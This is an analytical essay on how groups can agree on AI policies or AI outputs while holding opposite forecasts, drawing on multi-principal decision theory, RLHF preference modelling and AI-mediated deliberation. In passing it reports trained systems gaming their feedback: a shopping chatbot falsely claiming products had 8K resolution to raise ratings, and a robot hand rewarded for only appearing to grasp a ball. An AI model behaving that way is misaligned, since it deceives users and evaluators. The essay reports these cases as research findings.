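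Some conditional promises let the company judge whether the condition has been met. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and believes that people can build AI safely. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him as adding that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". A researcher who expects the evidence to change Amodei's mind and an investor who expects that it never will could both welcome this promise. Because it sets no test or threshold, outsiders could not tell whether the condition had been met.

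Amodei has also proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors. Anthropic already uses a 14-day version internally, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A speed limit restricts only those who would otherwise go faster. People who think bottlenecks will keep progress slow can support it because they expect it to restrict almost nothing, and people who expect an intelligence explosion can support it because they expect it to slow development within months. Whether this is a problem depends on how the first group would react if the limit did start to slow development. A company whose revenue depends on the next model would then have a stronger motive to oppose it than a researcher whose forecast was wrong.

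A large coalition already supports building tools of this kind. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories, including Amodei. The total soon passed 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories do not ask for an immediate pause, and Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) describes the aim as mechanisms that could slow AI "when needed".

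Amodei and Lifland both want AI development paced but disagree about how. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. He reads Amodei as thinking that careful choices at home could make the risks very small. Their support for the tools seems fairly robust, since Amodei says he would stop development if he changed his mind about safety, and a slowdown within the United States would need some of the same tools. They disagree about when to use them, and a rule that decided this in advance would be much closer to the trigger clause, especially if each side signed expecting the evidence to support its view.

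The coalition may also disagree about what "pacing" means. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing the frontier" to mean controlling when developers build systems above a specified level of capability. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) uses it to mean choosing how fast development proceeds, which could include speeding up when security is good enough. He sees a "fragile consensus" behind an idea that nobody has yet defined in practice. Part of the agreement may therefore be only on the phrase, and would break down when someone drafted a bill.

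### What signatures and surveys leave out

Researchers rarely ask signatories for their reasons, but Struckman and Kupiec did in *Why They're Worried* (2023). They studied the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 50,000 people signed the letter within two months. They emailed 143 of the early signatories, received 37 responses and interviewed 21 people.

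Almost none of them expected the pause to happen when they signed. Some wanted to get regulators' attention, some wanted to alert the public, and others hoped to give companies an excuse to be more careful. Their worries ranged from misinformation and unemployment to human extinction, though most did not share the more apocalyptic fears expressed in the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Three years later, Vardi also endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, but we can't tell from his signature how much of it he agrees with.

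Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, told Struckman and Kupiec that he neither expected nor hoped for a pause, and that he did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. He signed because he thought the letter was the only way to attract so much attention from the media and regulators. He sincerely supported the letter, but not the policy it proposed. If he had thought governments would impose the pause, he would have had a good reason not to sign.

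The sample is small, and people who answer such emails may differ from those who don't, so we can't estimate how many of the 50,000 reasoned like Perilli. But his case shows that a government should not assume that everyone who signed wants the policy. A signature doesn't show what the signatory expects to happen, whether they expect anyone to act on the text, or what alternative they had in mind.

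Opinion polls reach people who never sign open letters, but the published figures usually have the same gap. An Associated Press-NORC poll from October 2026, cited by josefely (2026) in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slowly. josefely lists possible reasons for wanting a slowdown, including carbon emissions, lost jobs, cyberattacks and the concentration of political power.

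Most of these reasons are compatible, but some supporters may have conflicting forecasts. Suppose two people among the 64 percent want fewer data centers, one because they think AI is overhyped and wastes electricity, and the other because they think it will soon be powerful enough to be dangerous. If AI proved to be mostly hype, the second person would lose interest in a slowdown. If it proved to be very powerful, the first might decide that cheap medical research was worth the electricity.

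The campaign behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration polled 1,004 likely US voters in March 2026, and 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone had proved it safe. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people who had published at or attended top AI conferences, in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

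These percentages come from different groups, and even percentages from the same group would not show how people's forecasts relate to their policy views. In a single group with these percentages, the share who both supported the prohibition and saw at least a 10 percent chance of disaster could be anywhere from 7 to 38 percent. At least 31 percent would support the prohibition while putting the chance of disaster below 10 percent. They might think a 5 percent chance is already too high, want the prohibition for other reasons, or not expect it to affect anything they care about. Only the last reason would suggest that their support depends on a forecast.

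Struckman and Kupiec came closer than the polls to asking the right questions. Their form asked signatories how much they agreed that a moratorium on AI was necessary and, separately, that one would happen. A survey could also ask everyone who supports a policy whether they would still support it if they learned that the people who disagree with their forecast were right.

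## What does an AI system do when it serves people with different beliefs?

Suppose the safety group and the industry group let a shared AI system make decisions for both of them. If each group judges the system by its own forecast, the design they both like best may be one that settles bets between them. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves that a machine acting for several people or organizations (its principals) must, over time, give more weight to the interests of whichever principal better predicted what the machine has observed.

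Critch and Russell wanted designs for a shared AI system that two nations would each prefer to building their own. If the nations can't agree on how a shared system should behave, each may build a separate one, and a race would leave both with less time to make their systems safe.

### A bet over a cake

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that is about to see a cake. The robot can give the whole cake to one of them or split it in half. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green.

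If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get a utility of 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each sees a 90% chance of getting 30, for an expected utility of 27, so both prefer this policy. But under a shared forecast, Alice would prefer it to an even split only if the chance of red were above 2/3, and Bob only if it were below 1/3. No single forecast meets both conditions, so the policy fails No-Betting Pareto. It also produces a total utility of 30 whatever the color, compared with 40 from an even split.

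A robot with fixed weights would never follow this policy. Suppose it looks at the cake and then maximizes *r* times Alice's utility plus 1 − *r* times Bob's. It will give Alice everything if *r* is above 2/3, give Bob everything if *r* is below 1/3, and split the cake if *r* is between the two. The color could matter only by breaking a tie when *r* is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, and even then one of them would have an expected utility of no more than 20.

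### How the weights change

Critch and Russell call a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy would raise one principal's expected utility without lowering another's, with each principal using their own beliefs. They prove that a policy for two principals is Pareto optimal if and only if there are starting weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ such that, at every step, the machine chooses the action that maximizes

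*w*₁ × *P*₁ × *E*₁ + *w*₂ × *P*₂ × *E*₂.

Here *P*₁ is the probability, under the first principal's initial beliefs, of everything the machine has observed so far, given the machine's actions. *E*₁ is the utility this principal would expect from the action after learning the same things. *P*₂ and *E*₂ are the same quantities for the second principal, and the result extends to any number of principals.

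Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. With these weights, handing Alice the cake scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and handing it to Bob scores 3.

The proof has three main steps.

1. The machine can pick a policy at random before it starts, so the pairs of expected utilities it can offer form a convex shape. Any Pareto optimal pair lies on the edge of that shape and maximizes some weighted sum of the two expectations.
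2. This weighted sum is also what a single imaginary chooser would maximize. The chooser thinks that a coin toss, with probabilities *w*₁ and *w*₂, has decided whether the first principal's beliefs and goals are the correct ones or the second's are.
3. Such a chooser would follow Bayes' rule. A red cake is nine times as likely if Alice is right about the world, so seeing one multiplies the odds in favor of Alice's beliefs and goals by nine.

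When everyone has the same beliefs, *P*₁ and *P*₂ are always equal, so the weights never change and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

The imaginary coin ties each principal's goals to their forecasts. Critch (2017) acknowledges in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, that this link between what is true and what is worth pursuing is a fiction. For example, correctly predicting a cake's color doesn't give someone a better claim to eat it. The link follows from letting each principal judge the machine by their own beliefs. Any policy without the link leaves out a bet that both principals would like to make, even if the bet is about something unimportant. Critch and Russell mention two people who bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. A shared machine could settle such a bet by changing whose interests it puts first.

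The theorem assumes that the machine remembers everything it has seen and done, that it acts for a limited number of steps, and that the principals agree on which actions and observations are possible. They must also have common knowledge of the machine's policy and of each other's beliefs. This is demanding because each principal must know the other's forecast and still see no reason to change their own. By Aumann's theorem, people who share a prior and update correctly could not disagree in this way. If Bob had private evidence about the cake, Alice should want to learn from him before betting against him. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her starting weight in exchange for what he knows, but leaves the terms of the trade to future work.

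### The trigger clause as a machine

Suppose an AI system receives the evaluators' result and can halt deployment, fast-track the model or keep the status quo. The two groups start with equal weights, and one puts the probability of a dangerous finding at 0.9 while the other puts it at 0.1.

| | After a dangerous finding | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| **Shifting weights** (safety / industry) | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 |
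| Score for a halt | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = +0.6 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−3) = −2.6 |
| Score for the fast track | 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6 | 0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × 1 = +0.6 |
| What the machine does | Halts deployment | Fast-tracks the model |
| **Fixed weights** (safety / industry) | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Score for a halt or the fast track | −1 | −1 |
| What the machine does | Keeps the status quo | Keeps the status quo |

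The machine that shifts the groups' weights acts as the trigger clause would require, although nobody wrote the clause into it. A machine that averages the groups' beliefs with weights that stay equal never halts or fast-tracks anything.

The starting weights need not be equal, because the machine will carry out the whole bet as long as the safety group starts with between 25 and 75 percent of the weight. The result also depends on how strongly the groups disagree. If their forecasts were 0.7 and 0.3, a finding would shift the weights only to a ratio of seven to three. A halt would then score −0.2, so the machine would keep the status quo.

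The effect compounds when the machine makes a series of decisions. Suppose again that each group bases its forecast on ten earlier models. The safety group counts nine of them as dangerous, the industry group counts one, and both update as results come in. The safety group gives three findings of danger in a row a probability of 9/10 × 10/11 × 11/12 = 0.75. The industry group gives them 1/10 × 2/11 × 3/12, or 1 in 220. After three such findings, the weights are 165 to 1 in the safety group's favor.

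The machine would then halt the next two models even if the evaluators found nothing in them. It halts whenever the ratio of the safety group's weight to the industry group's is above 3 to 1, and the first clean result would reduce that ratio only to about 18 to 1 and the second to about 3.7 to 1. It would take a third clean result to make the weights equal again. The machine would be giving the safety group what it wants because that group was right earlier, which is nothing like carrying out the trigger clause. The industry group couldn't regain weight by changing its mind, because its weight depends on the beliefs it started with.

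### What happens to the principal who is wrong

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tests how a small system of this kind treats the losing side. The system moved around a grid that contained two goals. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would work as intended. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ground was slippery, so that one move in five would go wrong.

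Desai and colleagues first ran the machine on ground that was not slippery. It set off towards goal 2, but after eight successful moves it turned around and headed for goal 1. Under the second principal's beliefs, eight successes in a row had a probability of only 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent. The researchers then used simulations to estimate how much reward the second principal would have expected at each point. The estimate stayed high until the machine turned, then fell sharply.

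On slippery ground, the first move went wrong. The first principal had considered this impossible, so that principal's weight fell to zero. It could never recover, because zero times any later probability is still zero. A principal who is merely overconfident can lose all influence this way after one surprise.

Desai and colleagues worry that principals who are losing may be tempted to end the cooperation. If the industry group could return to the status quo whenever the evaluators found a danger, it would avoid its loss of 3, but the safety group would never get its halt. If the safety group could likewise leave after a clean result, both would expect 0 from the machine instead of 0.6. The design therefore works only if the parties can bind themselves in advance, and the party with the least say over what the machine does next will most want to leave.

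Economists have found the same pattern in financial markets. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that in any Pareto optimal allocation, only people's beliefs and patience determine who keeps consuming in the long run. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, simulated two people who can bet on every future event. One knows that two states are equally likely, while the other believes one of them has a 55 percent chance. After 100 periods, the second person's share of total consumption has fallen on average from 0.493 to 0.432, a welfare loss equivalent to a permanent 6.45 percent cut in consumption. The second person attributes the losses to bad luck and still expects to end up with all the consumption.

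That error was small, and the losses were gradual because people in the simulation can divide their consumption as finely as they like. An AI system that must instead choose between a halt and a fast track can stop serving one side all at once.

The number of principals also matters. Blume and colleagues describe a town divided into *N* equal groups, each certain that a different state will occur and that a proposal will benefit it only in that state. Everyone supports the proposal, even though everyone knows that only one group in *N* will gain. If a machine with shifting weights served a hundred such groups, it would end up working for only one of them.

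### Ways to soften the losses

Blume and colleagues study borrowing limits, which cap how much a person can lose by betting, and taxes on trades, which slow the losses. The counterpart for an AI system would be a minimum weight for each principal. In the trigger clause, a minimum above 25 percent would prevent the bet, because neither group could reach the 75 percent of the weight it needs. A lower minimum would let the system act on the first result but stop a run of findings from pushing the weights to 165 to 1. Either rule would sometimes override a preference that both groups share.

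Another option is to divide control in proportion to the weights. The essay *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* describes two people with $100 each who bet on a coin. The narrator puts the chance of heads at 60 percent, and a friend called Kelly puts it at 10 percent. Each splits their money between heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs. If the coin lands heads, the narrator has $120 and Kelly has $20. Someone who had trusted them equally before the flip and then applied Bayes' rule would weight them in the same six-to-one ratio.

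Kelly still has $20 to spend, but Bob, with a tenth of the weight, gets no cake. This is because the robot uses the weights to choose the single best action, so a nine-to-one advantage is as good as total control. If the principals were sharing something divisible, such as a research budget, the robot could give each of them a share equal to their weight, but a halt is harder to divide.

### Would the principals report their beliefs honestly?

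Both designs need to know what the principals believe. One reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues thought that shifting weights would solve the problem of cheating, because principals gain influence by providing a model that explains the observations well (NeurIPS, 2018). But Critch listed honest reporting among the unsolved problems.

The trigger clause supports Critch. Suppose the safety group believes the probability of a finding is 0.9 but reports 0.6, while the industry group honestly reports 0.1. After a finding, the weights are six to one in the safety group's favor, and the machine still halts deployment. After a clean result, they are nine to four in the industry group's favor, which is too small a margin for a fast track, so the machine keeps the status quo. By understating its confidence, the safety group still gets the halt after a finding but avoids the fast track after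 a clean result. It now expects a payoff of 0.9 instead of 0.6, and the industry group expects to lose 0.3.

The industry group can respond by reporting 0.4. Neither result then moves the weights far enough for the machine to act, so both groups expect to gain nothing. Dishonesty here prevents a bet that a critic of spurious unanimity would have wanted to prevent anyway. But it also removes the main attraction of shifting weights, which was that everyone had a reason to sign.

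Another NeurIPS reviewer doubted that even honest people could state their beliefs precisely enough, and thought that people often prefer a fair arrangement to one that is Pareto optimal but favors others.

### When fixed weights are better

A machine that gives each group's interests a fixed weight can still learn who forecasts well. After a finding, it could give the safety group's forecast of the next model nine times as much credence as the industry group's and still count both groups' interests equally. This separates trust in a group's forecasts from the weight on its interests, which the theorem ties together. That seems the right way to treat evidence, because a good record of predicting test results is a reason to trust someone's next prediction, but not to care more about what happens to them.

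Principals may refuse to use a machine with fixed weights. Suppose each group could build its own system and expects 0.3 from doing so. Both would accept a shared machine with shifting weights, which offers each 0.6, and refuse one with fixed weights, which offers 0. If building separate systems meant a race that endangered everyone, a government might reasonably prefer a shared machine that settles the groups' bets by shifting weights, even if it disregarded their unanimous preference for such a machine. That argument depends on the harm of a race, and it holds only if the side that loses its bet can't start one later.

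Without such a threat, the choice depends mostly on who bears the losses. Critch and Russell give the examples of office software that a team controls jointly and household robots that a family shares. If two colleagues want their assistant to favor whoever turns out to be right about a deadline, the software seems to have little reason to refuse. A system that decides whether to release dangerous models is different because it exposes the public to the results of a bet that only the two groups made.

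### Work since 2025 and deployed systems

Recent research on AI systems with several principals mostly doesn't address differing beliefs. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) is an exception. It studies how any number of people and AI systems can reach approximate agreement on many objectives without starting from a common prior. Two parties with a common prior can probably come within a small margin of agreement, and the number of messages they need doesn't depend on how complicated the world is. They need on the order of 2,000 messages for a margin of 0.1 and a 95 percent chance of success. The paper drops the common prior because we can't expect an AI system to share one with every person on every task. It studies how to reach agreement, whereas Critch and Russell ask what a machine should do after an attempt to agree has failed.

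*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* also allows for different priors, but it specifies which probabilities a planner should consider, not how to change people's weights as evidence arrives.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, come closer to systems in use. They describe an assistant that maximizes a weighted sum of its users' utilities, but someone outside the system sets the weights in advance, and the users' beliefs play no part. They tested 26 models on tasks such as handling conflicting orders from a chief executive who wants to halt development of a new model and an engineer who wants to continue. The correct answer depended on the users' authority and the company's interests. Most models followed instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy, for example, fell from 94.2 to 86.8 percent.

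No deployed system is known to shift weights as the theorem requires. Yang and colleagues report that developers build most systems to serve one principal at a time. The interfaces they tested had no separate roles for different users, so they had to put everyone's requests into a single user's message. They warn that, without an explicit rule for resolving conflicts, a model's priorities may shift by accident toward whoever writes most assertively or appears most often, regardless of whose forecasts were accurate.

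Anyone building such a system deliberately would also have to choose the starting weights, which the theorem does not specify. As Critch points out, a machine that serves one principal and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) treats whose interests come first as a governance choice, not a purely technical one. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, takes a similar view and argues that the people a system affects need ways to contest such decisions after it is in use. That would be especially important with shifting weights, since a group could begin with an equal say and lose nearly all of it after three test results.

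## Can preference data and AI-mediated deliberation hide disagreement about facts?

Preference data and AI-mediated deliberation can hide disagreement about facts because both usually record what people prefer rather than what they expect to happen. Critch and Russell's machine needs everyone's forecasts, but developers who train language models on human feedback usually ask people only which response is better.

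### What a comparison records

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives every response a score that predicts these choices, and train the language model to produce responses with high scores. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers response *a* to response *b* is

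*e*^*u*(*a*) / (*e*^*u*(*a*) + *e*^*u*(*b*)),

where *u* is the score. If 95 percent of raters choose *a*, the fitted scores will differ by about 2.9 (the natural logarithm of 95/5), whatever the raters' reasons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this formula assumes all raters form their preferences in the same way.

A rater's choice often depends on what they expect to happen next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot that can take one step to the left edge of a grid (path A) or two steps in the other direction (path B). Of two people who both want the robot to reach a treasure quickly, one who thinks the left edge is a dead end will choose B, while one who thinks the grid wraps around will choose A. In spurious unanimity, people with different goals and beliefs make the same choice. Someone who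 wanted to keep the robot away from the treasure, and thought the left edge was a dead end, would also choose A.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether changing people's beliefs changes their comparisons. Some participants first watched a self-driving car drive well, and others watched it drift across lanes and crash. They then compared a video of faster driving with one of more cautious driving. Those who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious videos. The effect was small, each group had 46 people, and the analysis used only answers given with very high confidence. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so a difference in values is unlikely to explain the result, though the crash may also have made people more nervous about driving in general.

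The response being rated can distort the rater's forecast. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), simulated customers asked a chatbot for shopping advice and rated it before finding out whether their purchase met their needs. As training went on, satisfaction rose but the real value of the purchases fell below zero. One trained model claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When raters saw a simulated outcome before rating, satisfaction and real value rose together. Most of these experiments used small, older models and AI raters instead of human ones, but showing the outcome first also worked better in a study with people.

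### Two raters and a cautious answer

Suppose a resident asks an AI model whether the town should approve a large data center beside its river. An independent review of the likely damage to the river is due next month. In one response, the model advises the town to wait, then reject the project if the review finds serious harm and approve it if not. In the other, it advises settling now for a data center half the size.

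Nadia would dislike the full project even if the river stayed clean, because of the noise. Omar wants the full project for the jobs, even if it harms the river. Nadia is 90 percent sure that the review will find harm, and Omar is 90 percent sure that it won't. Compared with the half-size project, each values their favorite outcome at +1 and the opposite outcome at −3. The numbers are the same as for the trigger clause, so each expects to gain 0.6 from waiting.

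| What the raters know, and the choice | Nadia | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| No finding yet: wait for the review, or settle for half? | Wait | Wait |
| The review found harm: reject, or settle for half? | Reject | Half |
| The review found no harm: approve in full, or settle for half? | Half | Approve |

If the developer asks only the first question, the data show full agreement. Two raters who trusted the review would have produced the same data. When the resident returns with the review's findings and asks what to do, the model can't infer from the data what Nadia or Omar would now want. If it predicts that people who recommended waiting will accept the result, it will be wrong about one of the two whatever the review finds.

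### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied how standard training handles unrecorded differences. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Their examples include a rater's identity and the criterion the rater used, and a rater's forecasts also fit the definition.

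They proved that, with enough data, standard training ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a rater will prefer it to another response. Suppose three of five raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60 percent of the time, so its average is 60 percent. B beats A only 40 percent of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70 percent. The reward model will score B above A, although most raters prefer A.

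The Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes as a known failure. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the rule favors responses that many people find acceptable over those with deep support. It could therefore favor responses that let each side expect the outcome it wants.

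Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Say 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20 percent gain 10. Showing it gives an average gain of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80 percent of the comparisons favor leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons, even with an unlimited number of them.

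Their remedy is to estimate a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that something unrecorded affects the choices. They tried this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the responses explained 53 percent of the variation in scores for the combined data, compared with 89 and 77 percent for the two parts separately. The researchers also tested prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for another version of the method when they scored each response by the bottom of its range.

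The remedy works by finding inconsistent choices, so it can't detect spurious unanimity. Nadia and Omar both choose to wait, so the estimated range for that response would be narrow.

Later methods often fit a separate reward model to each person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), for example, infers a new person's reward function from a few comparisons. This would help if Nadia and Omar had chosen differently, but they gave the same answer to the first question, so the method would learn the same thing about both from it. *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness as players in a negotiation, and lets training temporarily worsen one if the others gain enough. Each objective is still represented only by a reward score, which doesn't include a forecast.

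### Forms of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment is meant to preserve differences that a single score would erase. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of it, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to classify methods.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. Someone has to decide what counts as reasonable, and a poor choice can create a false balance between strong and weak positions. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if many people agree with it. This definition covers disputes about both facts and values without separating them. Such a model could show the resident that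 some people expect the review to find harm and others don't, but only if its developers had collected those reasons as well as the shared recommendation to wait.

A steerable model answers from the perspective that a user or developer specifies. Developers must decide which perspectives to allow, and broad labels can turn into stereotypes. The instruction "Answer as Omar would" also combines Omar's wish for jobs with his forecast about the river. A user who shared only the wish would need to specify the wish and the forecast separately.

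A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Nadia and Omar both recommend waiting, so a model that reproduced their answers perfectly would recommend waiting every time and could never reveal the conflict between them.

Recent work makes pluralistic models easier to build but doesn't obviously address beliefs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier system had to combine the output of several models. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three responses as acceptable or not, instead of picking a winner. For 79 percent of the 107 prompts, at least two responses each had the support of two of the three people who judged them. Choosing a single winner would have discarded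 the others. For instance, both 1957 and 1963 are defensible dates for Malaysia's independence, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963.

Chua and colleagues found agreement that standard methods miss, whereas in spurious unanimity those methods miss a conflict. But the study also asked for a short written reason with every rating, and such reasons could show that two people accept the same response because of opposite forecasts.

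Comparing AI models' outputs can miss differences in how they reach decisions. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested how faithfully models applied different organizations' values when making decisions. In one domain, models had similar accuracy in their final decisions even though they differed widely in how well they followed the intended process.

### Methods that model beliefs

Some researchers do represent beliefs separately, mostly beliefs about what an AI system has done or can do. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only moved in front of the ball, and evaluators watching on video rewarded it because they thought it had succeeded. If developers knew what the evaluators believed, they could treat the reward as approval of grasping.

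Recovering people's values from their comparisons requires a good account of their beliefs. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves results about when developers can do this, but assumes that the learning system knows how people form beliefs from what they see. Lang and Forré consider exact models of belief unrealistic because nobody has a full list of the features that a person pays attention to. They suggest using existing AI models to build a more flexible substitute, but have not tested the idea.

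Marklund and Van Roy do without such a model by asking for more comparisons. They score a path by the reward collected along it plus the person's estimate of what will follow. Given enough choices between paths that end at different points, they can recover the person's goal even if the estimate is wrong. For Nadia and Omar, this would mean adding comparisons in which the review has already reported, as in the last two rows of the table. Dandekar and colleagues instead include raters' beliefs about the system's abilities in their model, and recommend correcting those beliefs by showing raters how the system behaves.

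All of these methods interpret one person's feedback at a time, so a developer looking for spurious unanimity would still have to compare the beliefs of raters who agreed. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) found that 79 percent of the alignment papers it sampled neither defined nor described values. LaCroix separates objectives, information and principals as sources of misalignment, but "information" here mainly means what people know about the AI system, not their conflicting forecasts about the world.

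### Statements written for endorsement

AI systems can also help groups agree on a text. The best-known experiment is reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

1. Each member of a small group, usually of five, privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
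2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a ranked-choice voting rule combines the predictions to select the best ones.
4. The members rank these drafts and write critiques of the winner. The system then produces revised statements, and the members vote again.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The human mediators were other participants, who had some training and could earn a bonus for a winning statement. Groups also became less divided. In one set of experiments, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Groups that only read one another's opinions did not converge.

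*Beyond Majority*, a 2026 MIT thesis, applies a similar idea to policy proposals. Language models simulate how different groups would respond, using profiles based on survey data. The system then looks for rewordings that increase agreement while keeping the policy's original intent. The selected rewording increased simulated agreement, but the simulation matched real opinion poorly to begin with. In a separate survey, 58.1 percent of people agreed with a proposition, but the survey did not also test the original wording, so we can't tell whether rewording helped.

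### Does optimizing for endorsement favor bets?

Preference data and AI-mediated deliberation can in principle hide disagreement about facts, even if the system predicts everyone's preferences perfectly. Suppose Nadia and Omar are in a group of five with one person who thinks like Nadia, one who thinks like Omar, and one who trusts the review. The possible statements are "reject the project", "approve it in full", "settle for half" and "follow the review".

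Nadia's side ranks rejection first, then following the review, then the half-size project, then approval. Omar's side swaps approval and rejection. If the fifth person ranks following the review first, that option beats both rejection and approval by three votes to two, and the half-size project by five to none. It therefore wins under any rule that selects an option that beats each of the others head to head. But whatever the review finds, two of these four people will gain 1 and the other two will lose 3. If their utilities are comparable, the four would do better in total with the half-size project.

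No published test shows how often this happens. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* reports that predicting and combining people's rankings was the part of the Habermas Machine most responsible for strong endorsement, which is one reason for concern. The essay warns that optimizing for endorsement in much larger groups might produce short, bland statements. The machine also doesn't check facts, so it would not correct a false forecast in someone's opinion.

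There is also evidence against the worry that vague wording hides disagreement. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators'. An earlier study, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), found that members were more likely to dissent from a statement when their opinions had been secretly left out of generating it. If the statements had been vague enough for anyone to accept, leaving out those opinions should have made little difference.

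A statement can be clear even when its supporters hold conflicting forecasts. "Follow the review" is clear, and outside raters would probably say so. People can also converge on a policy for opposite reasons. Tessler and colleagues note that people may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, even if it doesn't entirely match their view.

### Asking about forecasts and values separately

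Developers could ask each rater how likely the review is to find harm, and which response they would prefer after each possible finding. A model could then tell the resident that both sides support waiting for the review but will disagree once it is out. Liang and colleagues' method of showing an outcome before asking for a rating could help, provided raters saw every disputed outcome, not just the one the AI system predicted.

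The number of questions grows quickly with the number of uncertain facts. One yes-or-no fact adds two comparisons and one probability. Three can combine in eight ways, so a complete record would need eight comparisons and seven probabilities in addition to the original question. Developers could save effort by asking only about prompts where the preference depends on a disputed fact, and by leaving out the probabilities at first. If Nadia and Omar disagree after every possible finding, their disagreement is a reason to ask more but does not prove a bet. In the audits compared earlier, no single outcome benefited both groups, yet some shared forecasts gave both reason to support the audits.

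Probabilities from raters may be unreliable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), annotators rated some responses twice. One response that merely repeated the user's words scored 1 in one rating and 47 in the other, and a similar response scored 1 and 91. Much smaller errors could matter here. If Nadia's real estimate is 0.9 but she reports 0.7, a developer would calculate that she expects to lose 0.2 by waiting. Her original choice shows that this can't be right, so the overall comparison is worth keeping as a check.

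A developer also has reason to ask people for forecasts before showing them any responses, because a confident response about the river could change the forecast the developer is trying to measure. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are.

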